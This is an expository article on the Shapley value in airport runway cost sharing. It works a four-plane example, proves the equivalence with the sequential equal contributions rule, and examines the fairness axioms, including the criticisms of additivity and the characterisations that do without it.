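# The Shapley value in airport cost sharing: its fairness axioms and the objections to them

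## The runway problem and the Shapley solution

In an airport problem, several users share the cost of a facility but need different amounts of it, and a facility large enough for one user serves everyone with smaller needs at no extra cost. The name comes from runways. A large jet needs a longer runway than a small propeller plane, but both can use the longer one, so an airport builds one runway long enough for its largest aircraft and has to recover the cost from all the operators who use it. Deciding how much each operator should pay is hard because most of the runway serves several of them at once.

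The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a general method of dividing a joint cost among the parties who cause it. For a runway, it splits the cost of each stretch equally among the aircraft that need that stretch. This rule appeared in a 1965 report for an association of American airlines and was found in 1973 to agree with Shapley's method.

Many other situations have the same structure. Examples in Thomson's survey *Cost allocation and airport problems* (2014, published in a journal in 2024) include ranchers along an irrigation ditch, who each need it only as far as their own land, and tenants of a building who all need lighting or security from the same hour but stop needing it at different times. In each case, the users can be ordered by need, and the user with the greatest need determines the total cost.

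### Four planes and one runway

Suppose that planes A, B, C and D use the same airport. A runway just long enough for A would cost 8 units of money, one for B 11, one for C 13 and one for D 18. These are the planes' stand-alone costs. Four separate runways would cost 50, but a runway long enough for D can serve all four planes, so their operators have to divide a cost of 18.

Under equal division each plane pays 4.5, so A, B and C together pay 13.5. A runway that serves all three costs only 13, so they would do better to build their own without D, even though each plane pays far less than it would for a runway alone (8 in A's case). D pays 4.5 but raises the cost of the runway by 5, and the smaller planes cover the remaining 0.5 for extra length they don't need.

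Equal division thus breaks the no-subsidy condition, which requires that no coalition (any group of users, from a single plane up to all four) pay more in total than its own facility would cost. Thomson concedes that breaking away is not always practical, and few airlines could build a second runway next to the first. Even when nobody can leave, the comparison with going alone shows whether some users are covering costs that belong to others.

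To state this exactly, number the $n$ users in order of need, so that their stand-alone costs satisfy $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_n$. The airport game is the cooperative game in which the cost of each coalition $S$ is the stand-alone cost of its largest member:

$$c(S)=\max_{i\in S} c_i .$$

The coalitions {A, C} and {A, B, C} each cost 13, and any coalition that includes D costs 18. An allocation is a list of payments $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that add up to the full cost $c_n$. The core is the set of allocations that meet the no-subsidy condition.

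Four planes form fifteen coalitions, but nobody needs to check fifteen conditions. No payment in the core can be negative, for if one user received money, the others would be paying more than the whole runway costs. Now take any coalition and add to it every plane smaller than its largest member. The coalition's cost stays the same and its total payment can only rise. If the enlarged coalition pays no more than its cost, neither does the original one. It is therefore enough to look at the smallest plane, the two smallest, and so on up the line. For the four planes, with payments that are not negative and add up to 18, the core comes down to

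$$x_A\le 8,\qquad x_A+x_B\le 11,\qquad x_A+x_B+x_C\le 13 .$$

Many allocations satisfy these conditions. D could pay all 18 and the others nothing, or A could pay 8, B 3, C 2 and D 5, so that each plane covers the extra length it needs beyond the next smaller plane. Both allocations are in the core, though D pays more than three times as much in the first as in the second. The no-subsidy condition rules out some divisions, such as 4.5 each, but doesn't determine a single one.

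### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley's method selects a single division of the cost. It treats the planes as arriving one after another at an empty site, each paying whatever it adds to the cost of serving those already there. If they arrive in the order B, D, A, C, then B pays 11 for a runway of its own length, D pays 7 to extend it, and A and C pay nothing because the runway is already long enough for them. A different order can give different payments, and nothing in the problem favours one order over another. A plane's Shapley value is the cost it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

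A pays 8 if it arrives first and nothing otherwise, because a runway of at least B's length already exists once anyone else has arrived. A arrives first in a quarter of the orders, so its share is 8/4, or 2.

B's payment depends on which airlines arrive before it. In 6 of the 24 possible orders, B arrives first and pays 11. In 2 orders, it arrives second, after A, and pays 3 to lengthen A's runway. In the remaining 16, C or D arrives before B, so B pays nothing. B's average payment is (6 × 11 + 2 × 3)/24 = 72/24 = 3.

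The usual formula does this counting for any cooperative game:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[c(S\cup\{i\})-c(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not include user $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of members in $S$. The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to the cost of $S$. The fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the users after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$. B adds cost to only two coalitions. The empty coalition has weight 1/4 and an added cost of 11, and the coalition of A alone has weight 1/12 and an added cost of 3, so the sum is again 3.

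A plane pays only if it is larger than every plane before it, so the 24 orders produce eight different lists of payments.

| Planes that pay, in order of arrival | Number of orders | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| C, D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| B, D | 3 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| B, C, D | 3 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| A, D | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, D | 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
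| A, B, D | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Average over all 24 orders** | | **2** | **3** | **4** | **9** |

The Shapley shares are 2, 3, 4 and 9.

### Splitting each segment equally

A second procedure gives the same four numbers without imaginary arrivals. It divides the runway into segments, each running from one user's need to the next larger need. A segment's cost is the difference between those users' stand-alone costs. The four segments here cost 8, 3, 2 and 5. All four planes need the segment that costs 8, so each pays 2 towards it. B, C and D need the next one and pay 1 each. C and D split the segment that costs 2, paying 1 each, and D alone pays for the last 5. In total, A owes 2, B owes 2 + 1 = 3, C owes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and D owes 2 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 9.

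Thomson calls this the sequential equal contributions rule. In symbols, user $i$ pays

$$x_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{c_j-c_{j-1}}{n-j+1},\qquad\text{where } c_0=0.$$

The sum has one term for each segment that user $i$ needs: $c_1/n$ for the first, $(c_2-c_1)/(n-1)$ for the second, and so on up to segment $i$. Each denominator is the number of users who need that segment. One can also compute the payments in order, starting with the smallest user, because each user pays what the next smaller user pays plus a share of one more segment.

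Airports usually charge per movement, meaning one landing or one take-off, and the rule still applies if each movement is treated as a separate user. Suppose that A lands five times in the period and the others once each. The segment that costs 8 is now shared among eight landings, at 1 each. A does not need the later segments, so their costs are divided as before, and the charges per landing become 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 8 for D. A's operator now pays 5 in total instead of 2, and each of the others pays 1 less than before.

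Why should averaging over arrivals and splitting segments give the same answer? Amano, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Ride Allocation on a Line*, a paper on passengers who share taxis, give a short proof that works for any number of users. Pick one segment, say the $j$-th, which costs $c_j-c_{j-1}$. Users $j, j+1,\dots,n$ need it, and there are $n-j+1$ of them. In any order of arrival exactly one user pays for this segment, namely the earliest arrival among those who need it. Until that moment nobody present has required a runway so long, and afterwards the segment is already there. Since all orders count equally, each of the $n-j+1$ users is the earliest of them in the same fraction of orders, $1/(n-j+1)$. Averaged over all orders, each therefore pays

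$$\frac{c_j-c_{j-1}}{n-j+1}$$

for the segment, which is an equal split. User $i$ needs segments 1 to $i$. Adding up its average payments for them gives the formula of the sequential equal contributions rule, and the two definitions agree.

B's share illustrates the proof. B comes first among the four planes in a quarter of the orders, so it pays an average of 2 for the segment costing 8. It comes before both C and D in a third of the orders, so it pays an average of 1 for the segment costing 3, which brings its share to 3.

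Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, reach the same result by writing the airport game as a sum of smaller games, one for each segment. In each smaller game, a coalition bears the segment's cost if any member needs the segment and nothing otherwise. Users who need the segment are interchangeable, so they split its cost equally, and users who do not need it add no cost, so they pay nothing. The Shapley value of the airport game is the sum of the Shapley values of the smaller games, because an average of sums equals the sum of the averages. The argument does not require the segments to lie in a single line, and they also prove the equivalence for ditches with branches.

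### Why no group has reason to leave

Some shared costs have no stable division. Suppose that a facility costing 6 could serve any one or two of three users, and that serving all three costs 10. No pair should pay more than 6, the cost of serving that pair alone. Each user belongs to two of the three pairs, so adding the three conditions limits twice the total payment to 18. Twice the required total is 20, so no division of the 10 meets all three conditions, and the core is empty.

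What goes wrong in that example is that the last user to join is expensive. A second user adds nothing to the cost and a third adds 4. Airport games never behave in this way. When user $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the cost rises by

$$c(S\cup\{i\})-c(S)=\max\{0,\;c_i-c(S)\},$$

which is the length still missing, priced. A larger coalition has at least as long a runway already, so the newcomer adds less or the same. D, for instance, adds 18 to an empty site, 10 if A is there, 7 if A and B are there, and 5 if all three are. Game theorists call a cost game with this property concave. (Authors who write costs as negative payoffs call the same property convexity.)

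Concavity guarantees that the Shapley shares lie in the core. In any order of arrival, each member of a coalition $S$ pays the cost it adds, and by concavity, outsiders who arrived earlier can only reduce that cost. Without outsiders, the members of $S$ would pay exactly $c(S)$ in total, so with outsiders they pay at most $c(S)$. The payments in every order therefore meet the no-subsidy condition for every coalition. The Shapley value is an average of these payments over the orders, so it meets the condition too.

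Geometrically, the eight lists in the table of arrivals are the corner points of the core. Bernárdez Ferradás, Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Cost Allocation for Airport Problems*, the manual of a software package that computes such allocations, give the number of corners as $2^{n-1}$ when all $n$ users have different costs, which makes eight for four planes. The Shapley allocation is the average of these corners, weighted by the number of arrival orders that lead to each. It therefore lies inside the core, away from the extremes in which D pays 18 or only 5.

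Thomson proves the same thing for segment splitting without mentioning concavity. As a group, the $i$ smallest users pay a fraction $i/n$ of the cost of the first segment, $(i-1)/(n-1)$ of the second, and so on down to $1/(n-i+1)$ of segment $i$, and nothing for later segments. None of these fractions exceeds one, so the group pays at most the full cost of segments 1 to $i$, which is its stand-alone cost. Under the Shapley shares, A, B and C together pay 9, compared with 13 for their own runway and 13.5 under equal division. Each plane's saving, its stand-alone cost minus what it pays, is 6 for A, 8 for B, and 9 each for C and D.

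### From a charging rule to a benchmark

The rule did not begin in game theory. Márkus and colleagues refer to it as the Baker–Thompson rule and trace it to two sources. One is Baker's *Airport runway cost impact study* of 1965, a report to the Association of Local Transport Airlines. The other is work by Thompson from 1971. (Thompson is not the Thomson of the survey.)

In *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (*Management Science*, 1973), Littlechild and Owen studied games in which the cost of any group equals the cost of its largest member. They found an easily calculated expression for the Shapley value of these games and observed that a rule already proposed for airport landing charges gave exactly the same amounts. This does not prove the rule fair, but it means that every argument for or against the Shapley value also applies to a charging rule that people in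 the industry had proposed for practical reasons.

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, pointed out that the debate on airport pricing had mostly concerned congestion, although congestion was negligible at most airports. Where aircraft rarely delay each other, a congestion charge raises little money, and the airport must still pay for its runway. They proposed treating aircraft types as members of a club who share its common costs, and drew on the Shapley value for one of their rules of thumb.

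Amano and colleagues describe the airport problem as the first successful application of the Shapley value. That success owes much to how easy the value is to calculate in this case. In general the calculation is laborious, because the formula uses the cost of every coalition, and 100 users form about $10^{30}$ coalitions. *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) cites a 1992 theorem by Faigle and Kern that any procedure that works for arbitrary games must look up a number of coalition costs that grows exponentially with the number of users. It also cites Deng and Papadimitriou's 1994 result that the calculation is in general "#P-complete", which means that it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check.

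Computing the Shapley value for a runway with 100 users requires sorting them by the runway they need and doing 100 divisions. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) puts the work at the order of $n \log n$ steps, which grows only slightly faster than the number of users. Because the exact values are easy to compute, airport games are also useful for checking methods that estimate Shapley values. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) includes an airport game with 100 players among its test cases for this reason.

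The rule is also used for other costs with the same structure, often under other names such as "serial cost sharing" and "standard solution". *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (2023) applies it to the services that keep an electricity grid stable when a generator fails. Generators that require the same amount of protection share its cost equally, and one that requires more pays the difference. Amano and colleagues report that the fair-division website Spliddit uses the rule to split taxi fares. In their example, four passengers ride from the same starting point and get out at distances 12, 24, 36 and 40, with a fare equal to the distance. They pay 3, 7, 13 and 17.

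Thomson adds that people new to the problem often come up with segment splitting by themselves. He makes this remark in a survey, without counting how many people do so or reporting what the others propose, so it carries less weight than the proofs. It fits the rule's history, in which a practical proposal preceded the theory. Stability cannot explain why this rule in particular became the benchmark, because several other rules also meet the no-subsidy condition. Dubey (1982) gave a stronger reason in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited*. He listed certain natural properties that a division of runway costs ought to have and proved that only the Shapley value has them all.

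## The four classical axioms and what each one does

In cost sharing, an axiom is a mathematically stated property that a fair rule should have. A characterisation is a theorem that exactly one rule satisfies a given list of axioms. Shapley proved such a theorem for cooperative games in general in 1953, and Dubey proved the corresponding theorem for runways in 1982.

Textbooks usually list four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity. To state them, let $N$ be the set of all users and $c$ a cost game. Let $\psi$ be any rule for dividing costs, where $\psi_i(c)$ is what user $i$ pays in $c$.

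### The axioms in words and symbols

Efficiency requires the payments to cover the cost of serving everyone, with nothing left over:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\psi_i(c)=c(N).$$

The axiom requires the charges for the four planes to add up to 18, because the airport has to recover its cost and is not entitled to more. It does not determine how the users split that total.

Symmetry requires two users to pay the same if they are interchangeable, meaning that either would add the same cost to any coalition:

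$$\text{if } c(S\cup\{i\})=c(S\cup\{j\})\text{ for every } S \text{ without } i \text{ and } j,\text{ then } \psi_i(c)=\psi_j(c).$$

Under symmetry, only costs should count, not an airline's name, nationality or seniority. Two users in an airport game are interchangeable exactly when they have the same stand-alone cost, so symmetry means that planes needing the same length of runway pay the same charge.

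The dummy axiom protects users who cause no cost. A user who adds nothing to any coalition pays nothing:

$$\text{if } c(S\cup\{i\})=c(S)\text{ for every } S\subseteq N,\text{ then } \psi_i(c)=0.$$

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, use a slightly wider version, in which a user who adds the same amount to every coalition pays that amount. Authors who prefer the wider version often use "null player" for a user who never adds anything.

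Additivity differs from the other three because it links separate problems. Suppose that the same users share two facilities, with cost games $c$ and $c'$. In the combined game, the cost of each coalition is the sum of its two costs. Additivity requires that

$$\psi_i(c+c')=\psi_i(c)+\psi_i(c')\quad\text{for every user } i.$$

Each user then pays the same in total whether the group divides the two costs separately or together.

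Shapley's own list had only three axioms. In the version given by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value*, one axiom covers both efficiency and dummies. It says that if players outside a coalition $T$ never add to the cost of any group, the members of $T$ must together pay $c(T)$. If $T$ contains everyone, this is efficiency. If $T$ contains everyone except one dummy, the members of $T$ pay the full cost, so the dummy pays nothing.

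### Why only one rule satisfies all four

Applied directly to the four planes, whose stand-alone costs are 8, 11, 13 and 18, efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom establish only that the payments add up to 18. No plane is a dummy, because each adds its full stand-alone cost if it arrives at an empty site. Nor is any plane a dummy under the wider definition, because the amount each adds depends on which planes are already there. For example, A adds 8 to an empty site but nothing once B is there, and D adds between 5 and 18. Symmetry doesn't apply to any pair of planes, because all four need different runway lengths.

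Additivity makes the other axioms useful, because it allows the game to be replaced by simpler ones in which some planes are dummies and the rest are interchangeable. These are the segment games into which Márkus and colleagues divide the airport game, one for each stretch of runway. In terms of stand-alone costs for A, B, C and D,

$$(8,11,13,18)=(8,8,8,8)+(0,3,3,3)+(0,0,2,2)+(0,0,0,5).$$

Coalition costs add up in the same way. For example, the coalition {A, C} costs 8 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 13, which is the cost of C's runway.

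Under any rule that satisfies the four axioms, the four planes in the first segment game pay the same by symmetry, because they are interchangeable. By efficiency they pay 8 in total, so each pays 2. In the second game, A is a dummy and pays nothing, and B, C and D are interchangeable and must cover 3, so they pay 1 each. The same reasoning determines the payments in the other two games.

| Segment game | A | B | C | D |
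|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, for A, B, C and D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, for B, C and D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, for C and D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, for D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Sum, by additivity** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **9** |

Additivity then requires each plane to pay the sum of its column, so any rule that satisfies the four axioms must charge the planes 2, 3, 4 and 9.

This shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. To complete the proof, we use the orders of arrival to check that the Shapley value satisfies them. In every order the added costs sum to $c(N)$, so their averages do too. A dummy adds no cost in any order, so it pays nothing. If two users are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order swaps their payments, so their averages over all orders are equal. In any order, the cost a user adds in a combined game is the sum of the costs it adds in the two separate games,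 so the Shapley value is additive.

The same argument works for any number of users and any runway costs. For cooperative games in general, the proof needs one more step, because some games can't be built by adding segment games alone. One example is the earlier facility that costs 6 for any one or two of three users and 10 for all three. Its costs equal a game costing 10 that all three users need, plus a game costing 4 for each single user, minus a game costing 4 for each pair. A single user then costs 10 + 4 − 8 = 6, a pair costs 10 + 8 − 12 = 6, and all three cost 10 + 12 − 12 = 10. Moving the subtracted games to the other side of the equation allows additivity to be applied. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the general theorem this way, using a similar set of simple games. Runways never require subtraction, because no segment has a negative cost.

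### Dubey's theorem for runways

Shapley's theorem concerns rules that apply to every cooperative game, whereas an airport needs a rule only for runways. The theorem doesn't automatically cover this narrower case, because a rule that handles fewer problems has fewer ways to violate each axiom, so additional rules may satisfy them all.

Márkus and colleagues mention a case where this happens. Shapley's axioms single out his value on the class of monotone games, where an extra user never lowers the cost of a coalition, but not on the class of strictly monotone games, where an extra user always raises it. Strictly monotone games have no dummies in the narrow sense, so the dummy axiom excludes nothing, and equal division satisfies the other three axioms. The proof for the four planes avoids this problem only because the segment games are themselves airport games, in which some planes need no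 runway.

Dubey, in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited*, therefore began with a model of airport problems and stated the properties inside it. A problem in this model is simply a list of stand-alone costs $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and the properties do not mention coalitions. In the form that Thomson gives the theorem, the payments must add up to the largest stand-alone cost, and each user's payment must satisfy

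$$0\le x_i\le c_i .$$

Users with equal stand-alone costs must pay equal amounts. The rule must also be additive across any two problems in which the users have the same order of need. Only the sequential equal contributions rule, which is the Shapley value for runways, has all these properties.

The list contains no dummy axiom because the limits on payments make it unnecessary. A plane that needs no runway has a stand-alone cost of 0, so it must pay 0. The rest of the proof is the same as in the table, since the order of A, B, C and D is the same, with ties, in all four segment problems.

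Thomson calls the restricted form of additivity "conditional cost additivity" and uses a two-user example to show why the condition is necessary. The users' stand-alone costs are (1, 2) in one problem and (2, 1) in another. Serving both users costs 2 in each problem, so they pay 4 in total. Adding the two problems gives stand-alone costs of (3, 3), and serving both users then costs 3. Unrestricted additivity would require them to pay 4 in the combined problem, but their payments must equal its cost of 3.

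Adding the lists causes the problem. If the users share two separate facilities, at two sites for instance, serving both users costs 2 + 2 = 4 and serving either one alone costs 3. This is a valid cooperative game, and the Shapley value charges each user 2. It is not an airport game, because two users who each cost 3 alone would cost only 3 together if they shared one runway. A list with one number per user cannot describe two facilities that rank the users differently.

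Márkus and colleagues express this observation geometrically by showing that the airport games for a fixed set of users form a union of finitely many convex cones. Each cone corresponds to one ranking of the users. Adding two games in the same cone, or multiplying one by a positive number, always gives another airport game. The sum of two games with different rankings may not be an airport game, so the class as a whole is not convex. In their two-user example, serving either user alone costs 2/3 and serving both costs 1. This game is an average of three airport games but isn't one itself, because in an airport game two users who each cost 2/3 alone would also cost 2/3 together.

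For this reason they require additivity only when the sum of two games remains in the class. They prove uniqueness within each ranking and then combine the results. A game in which some users have equal needs belongs to several rankings, but this causes no conflict because the answer is the Shapley value in all of them. They also show that each of Dubey's runway properties, or a combination of them, implies one of Shapley's general axioms, so Dubey's theorem follows from their version of Shapley's.

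The same proof covers irrigation ditches with branches, and Márkus and colleagues had already circulated it for that case in a 2011 working paper. In one of their examples, user 1 has its own ditch, which costs 12. Users 2 and 3 are on another branch, where the section to user 2 costs 5 and the section from there to user 3 costs 8. The cost of the network is the sum of three segment games: 12 for user 1, 5 for users 2 and 3, and 8 for user 3. The axioms lead to payments of 12, 2.5 and 10.5, which add up to 25. User 1 is a dummy in Osborne and Rubinstein's wider sense, because it adds 12 to the cost of every coalition it joins, and so it pays 12.

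### Dropping one axiom at a time

Each axiom is necessary because, without it, some other rule also satisfies the remaining three and can divide the 18 very differently.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Each plane pays what it adds to the other three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Symmetry | The planes pay in the fixed order B, D, A, C | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
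| Dummy | All planes pay equally | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Additivity | All planes that need any runway pay equally | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Without the efficiency axiom, the airport could charge each plane only the amount by which the total cost would fall if that plane stayed away. This rule treats equals equally and charges dummies nothing, but it raises 5 and leaves 13 unpaid. Charging every plane its stand-alone cost raises 50, which is more than the total cost of 18.

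Without symmetry, the airport could pick one order of arrival and use it for every problem, which Thomson calls a priority rule. It could also average over only the orders in which one particular player comes first, as Osborne and Rubinstein suggest. If that player is A, the payments are 8, 1, 2 and 7. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates a theorem by Weber that replaces symmetry with monotonicity. In terms of costs, monotonicity means that nobody receives money in a game where extra users never lower the cost. The rules that remain are exactly the weighted averages over orders of arrival, with any weights that add up to one.

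For a runway, the axioms other than symmetry ensure that the division lies in the core, and symmetry determines which point in the core it is. The payments in the different orders are the corner points of the core, so their weighted averages make up the whole core, and any division that meets the no-subsidy condition comes from some rule of Weber's kind.

A milder departure from symmetry is to give users weights and split the cost of each segment in proportion to them, as Thomson's weighted sequential equal contributions rule does. With weights of 5 for A and 1 for each of the others, the four planes pay 5, 2, 3 and 8. They would pay the same totals if each landing counted as a user and A landed five times while the others landed once. This division is therefore symmetric among landings but not among airlines, so what the axiom requires depends on who counts as a user. The axiom also assumes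 that users who need the same segment are alike in every way that matters, which may not be true.

Without the dummy axiom, equal division is the obvious rule, and it breaks the no-subsidy condition on this runway. The axiom's contribution is clearer in a compromise where each plane pays the average of its Shapley share and an equal share, so that A pays 3.25, B 3.75, C 4.25 and D 6.75. This compromise is efficient, symmetric and additive. It also meets the no-subsidy condition here, since A, B and C together pay 11.25, less than the 13 that their own runway would cost. Yet A pays 0.625 towards the last segment, which only D needs. This can't be seen by comparing A's total payment with its stand-alone cost of 8. The dummy axiom excludes the compromise because additivity makes the axiom apply to each segment separately.

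Osborne and Rubinstein's example of a rule without additivity charges each dummy its own cost and splits the rest equally among the other users. The runway has no dummies, so its four planes pay 4.5 each when the rule divides the whole cost at once. If the rule divides the four segment costs separately, planes pay nothing for the segments they don't need, and their total payments are the Shapley shares of 2, 3, 4 and 9. The nucleolus, which makes the worst-off coalition's saving as large as possible, is another well-known rule satisfying every axiom except additivity.

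### Is additivity a principle of fairness?

The proof relies on additivity more than on any other axiom, and additivity has also drawn the most criticism. Osborne and Rubinstein quote Luce and Raiffa's 1957 objection that the axiom "strikes us as a flaw in the concept of value" and themselves call it "mathematically convenient but hard to motivate". They add that Myerson took a less negative view in 1991. In the lecture slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, Endriss (2025) finds the justifications for the other three axioms convincing and notes that some may disagree with additivity.

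Osborne and Rubinstein object that people may behave in a combined game in ways unrelated to their behaviour in either game alone. Suppose a firm negotiates with one partner over a patent and with another over a factory. If it settles both in one meeting, it can use its position in one negotiation to gain an advantage in the other, and new alliances become possible. A prediction of what the firm will obtain from the joint meeting therefore need not equal the sum of the predictions for two separate meetings. This objection is strong if the Shapley value is meant to predict the outcome of bargaining, but weaker if an airport uses the value as a rule for dividing its own costs, because the airport can divide two costs separately whatever the airlines might have negotiated.

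Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful. Their objection concerns a different use of the Shapley value, in which the "players" are the inputs of a statistical model and the "payoff" is its prediction. The objection is harder to sustain for costs, because two bills for the same airport add up to a larger bill, in the same currency and for the same users.

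Osborne and Rubinstein accept a version of this reply. They find additivity somewhat more attractive for sharing costs than for strategic interaction, because in cost sharing it means that a user's payment for two services is the sum of the payments for each. Thomson gives examples from airports. The cost of each runway segment may have several parts, such as land, materials and maintenance. One list of costs may give the estimate before construction and another the overruns. Two facilities that every plane uses may also be built at the same time in different places.

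An overrun shows what can go wrong without additivity. Suppose the last segment, which only D needs, costs 4 more than planned, and the airport splits each bill equally among all the planes that need anything on it. If it sends a separate bill for the overrun, D pays 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 and the others pay 4.5 each. If it adds the overrun to the main bill, the total is 22 and everyone pays 5.5. Combining the bills moves 3 units from D to the smaller planes. Under the Shapley value, D pays 13 either way, and the others pay 2, 3 and 4. It is a recognisable idea of fairness that payments should not depend on how an accountant groups the costs, and this is a better argument for additivity than mathematical convenience.

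Still, the reply is weaker than it seems, because the uniqueness proof requires additivity across segments, and invoices for land and materials don't usually come segment by segment. Suppose the four planes' stand-alone costs consist of (4, 5, 6, 8) for land and (4, 6, 7, 10) for construction. Additivity across these two items still allows equal division, under which each plane pays 2 for land and 2.5 for construction, or 4.5 in total.

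An airport may build a runway for its present aircraft and extend it years later for a larger one, or it may resurface only the far end. A bill for the extension alone has the form (0, 0, 0, 5). Additivity means that D owes the same whether the airport builds the runway in stages or all at once.

Dubey's limits on payments also help where no such bill exists. Suppose every plane needs some runway but three of them need very little, with stand-alone costs of (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 5.01) for A, B, C and D. No plane may pay more than its stand-alone cost, so A, B and C together pay at most 0.03. This rules out equal division, which would charge each of them about 1.25. As the three small costs shrink towards zero, D's payment approaches the full cost of the segment. Together with additivity across such problems, this leads back to the Shapley shares, even though nobody has ever billed a segment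 separately. But it requires additivity for problems that an airport may never face, so the defence can't rest on actual invoices alone.

The items must also rank the planes in the same order, which Thomson expects in many applications. However, if runway length and surface strength depend on different characteristics of a plane, one plane might need a shorter runway but a stronger surface than another. The costs of length and strength for the two planes would then resemble (1, 2) and (2, 1). Shapley's general form of additivity still covers these costs, but the joint problem is no longer an airport problem, so Dubey's theorem does not apply.

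A person can also reject additivity on moral grounds, without appealing to strategic behaviour or mathematical taste. Someone who cares about each airline's total burden may want A to pay more towards the first segment because it pays nothing towards the last one. Combined with the other axioms, additivity forbids this, since the division of one segment's cost can't depend on who pays for another. Separate invoices show that an airport can divide its costs item by item, but whether it should do so is a moral question that accounting practice can't settle.

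Defenders can at least assume less. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms single out the Shapley value of a particular game even when they are applied only to games formed by adding and subtracting its subgames, which are versions of the same problem with some users left out. For a runway, this means nobody has to accept additivity across unrelated costs, though the argument still depends on adding games together. Other characterisations do without additivity. Basteck and Huettner (2023), for example, replace it with the requirement that no coalition can manipulate the division to its members' advantage, and still arrive at the Shapley value.

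## Other fairness principles that lead to the same shares

Several characterisations of the Shapley value for runways do not use additivity. Their axioms deal with changes at a single airport, such as a plane needing a longer runway than before or an airline leaving. All these characterisations keep efficiency and lead to charges of 2, 3, 4 and 9 for the four planes.

### Protecting small users from larger needs

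Suppose that D's operator buys a bigger aircraft and the airport extends the runway for it. A does not need the extension. The axiom of independence of larger costs requires A's bill to stay the same. In general, a user's payment must not change when users whose stand-alone costs are at least as large come to need more. Writing $x_i(c)$ for what user $i$ pays when the stand-alone costs are $c$, the axiom requires that

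$$x_i(c')=x_i(c)\quad\text{if } c'_i=c_i,\; c'_j=c_j \text{ whenever } c_j<c_i,\text{ and } c'_j\ge c_j \text{ for all other } j.$$

Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, developed the idea for a different problem, in which users order quantities of a good and each additional unit costs more to produce than the one before. The user with the smallest order pays an equal share of what the total cost would be if everyone had ordered that amount. Suppose that $q$ units cost $q^2$ and three users order 1, 2 and 3 units. If all three had ordered 1 unit, the cost would be 9, so the smallest user pays 3. Raising the other two orders to 2 units brings the cost to 25, and those two users split the increase of 16, so the middle user pays 3 + 8 = 11. Raising the largest order to 3 units adds another 11, which the largest user pays alone, for a total of 22. If the largest user orders 4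 units instead of 3, its bill rises to 35 and the other two still pay 3 and 11.

Thomson credits Moulin and Shenker with the theorem that, for runways, only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and independence of larger costs. The proof starts with four planes that all need a runway of A's length, then lengthens the runway in steps.

| Stand-alone costs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
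| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8, 11, 11, 11 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8, 11, 13, 13 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8, 11, 13, 18 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

In the top row, symmetry and efficiency give each plane a bill of 2. When the other three planes come to need a runway costing 11, independence holds A's bill at 2. The remaining 9 falls on three planes with equal needs, so they pay 3 each. Next, C and D come to need a runway costing 13. The bills of A and B stay fixed, and C and D split the remaining 8. In the last step only D's need grows, so D pays whatever the others do not. For any number of users, the same reasoning gives

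$$x_i=\frac{c_i-(x_1+\dots+x_{i-1})}{n-i+1}.$$

The constrained equal contributions rule, which makes total payments as equal as the no-subsidy condition allows, violates the axiom. When C and D both need a runway costing 13, it charges every plane 3.25. When D's cost rises to 18, it charges A, B and C about 4.33 each and D only 5.

The theorem would not hold if A were protected only against growth in the largest plane. The nucleolus gives A that protection, because D pays the whole cost of any further extension it needs. But A's share under the nucleolus still depends on what C needs. A would pay 2.75 if C needed a runway costing 11, but pays 3.25 because C needs one costing 13.

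### Paying only for one's own added costs

The game theorist Peyton Young proposed a principle in 1985 that applies to every cooperative game. If a change in circumstances raises what a user adds to some coalitions and lowers what it adds to none, the user's payment should not fall:

$$\text{if } c'(S\cup\{i\})-c'(S)\ge c(S\cup\{i\})-c(S)\text{ for every } S \text{ without } i,\text{ then }\psi_i(c')\ge\psi_i(c).$$

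If a user's added costs are the same in both games, the condition holds in both directions, so the user must pay the same in both. The proof uses only this consequence, called marginality. Young showed that only the Shapley value satisfies marginality, efficiency and symmetry together. Márkus and colleagues describe this as the first characterisation of the value that does not use additivity.

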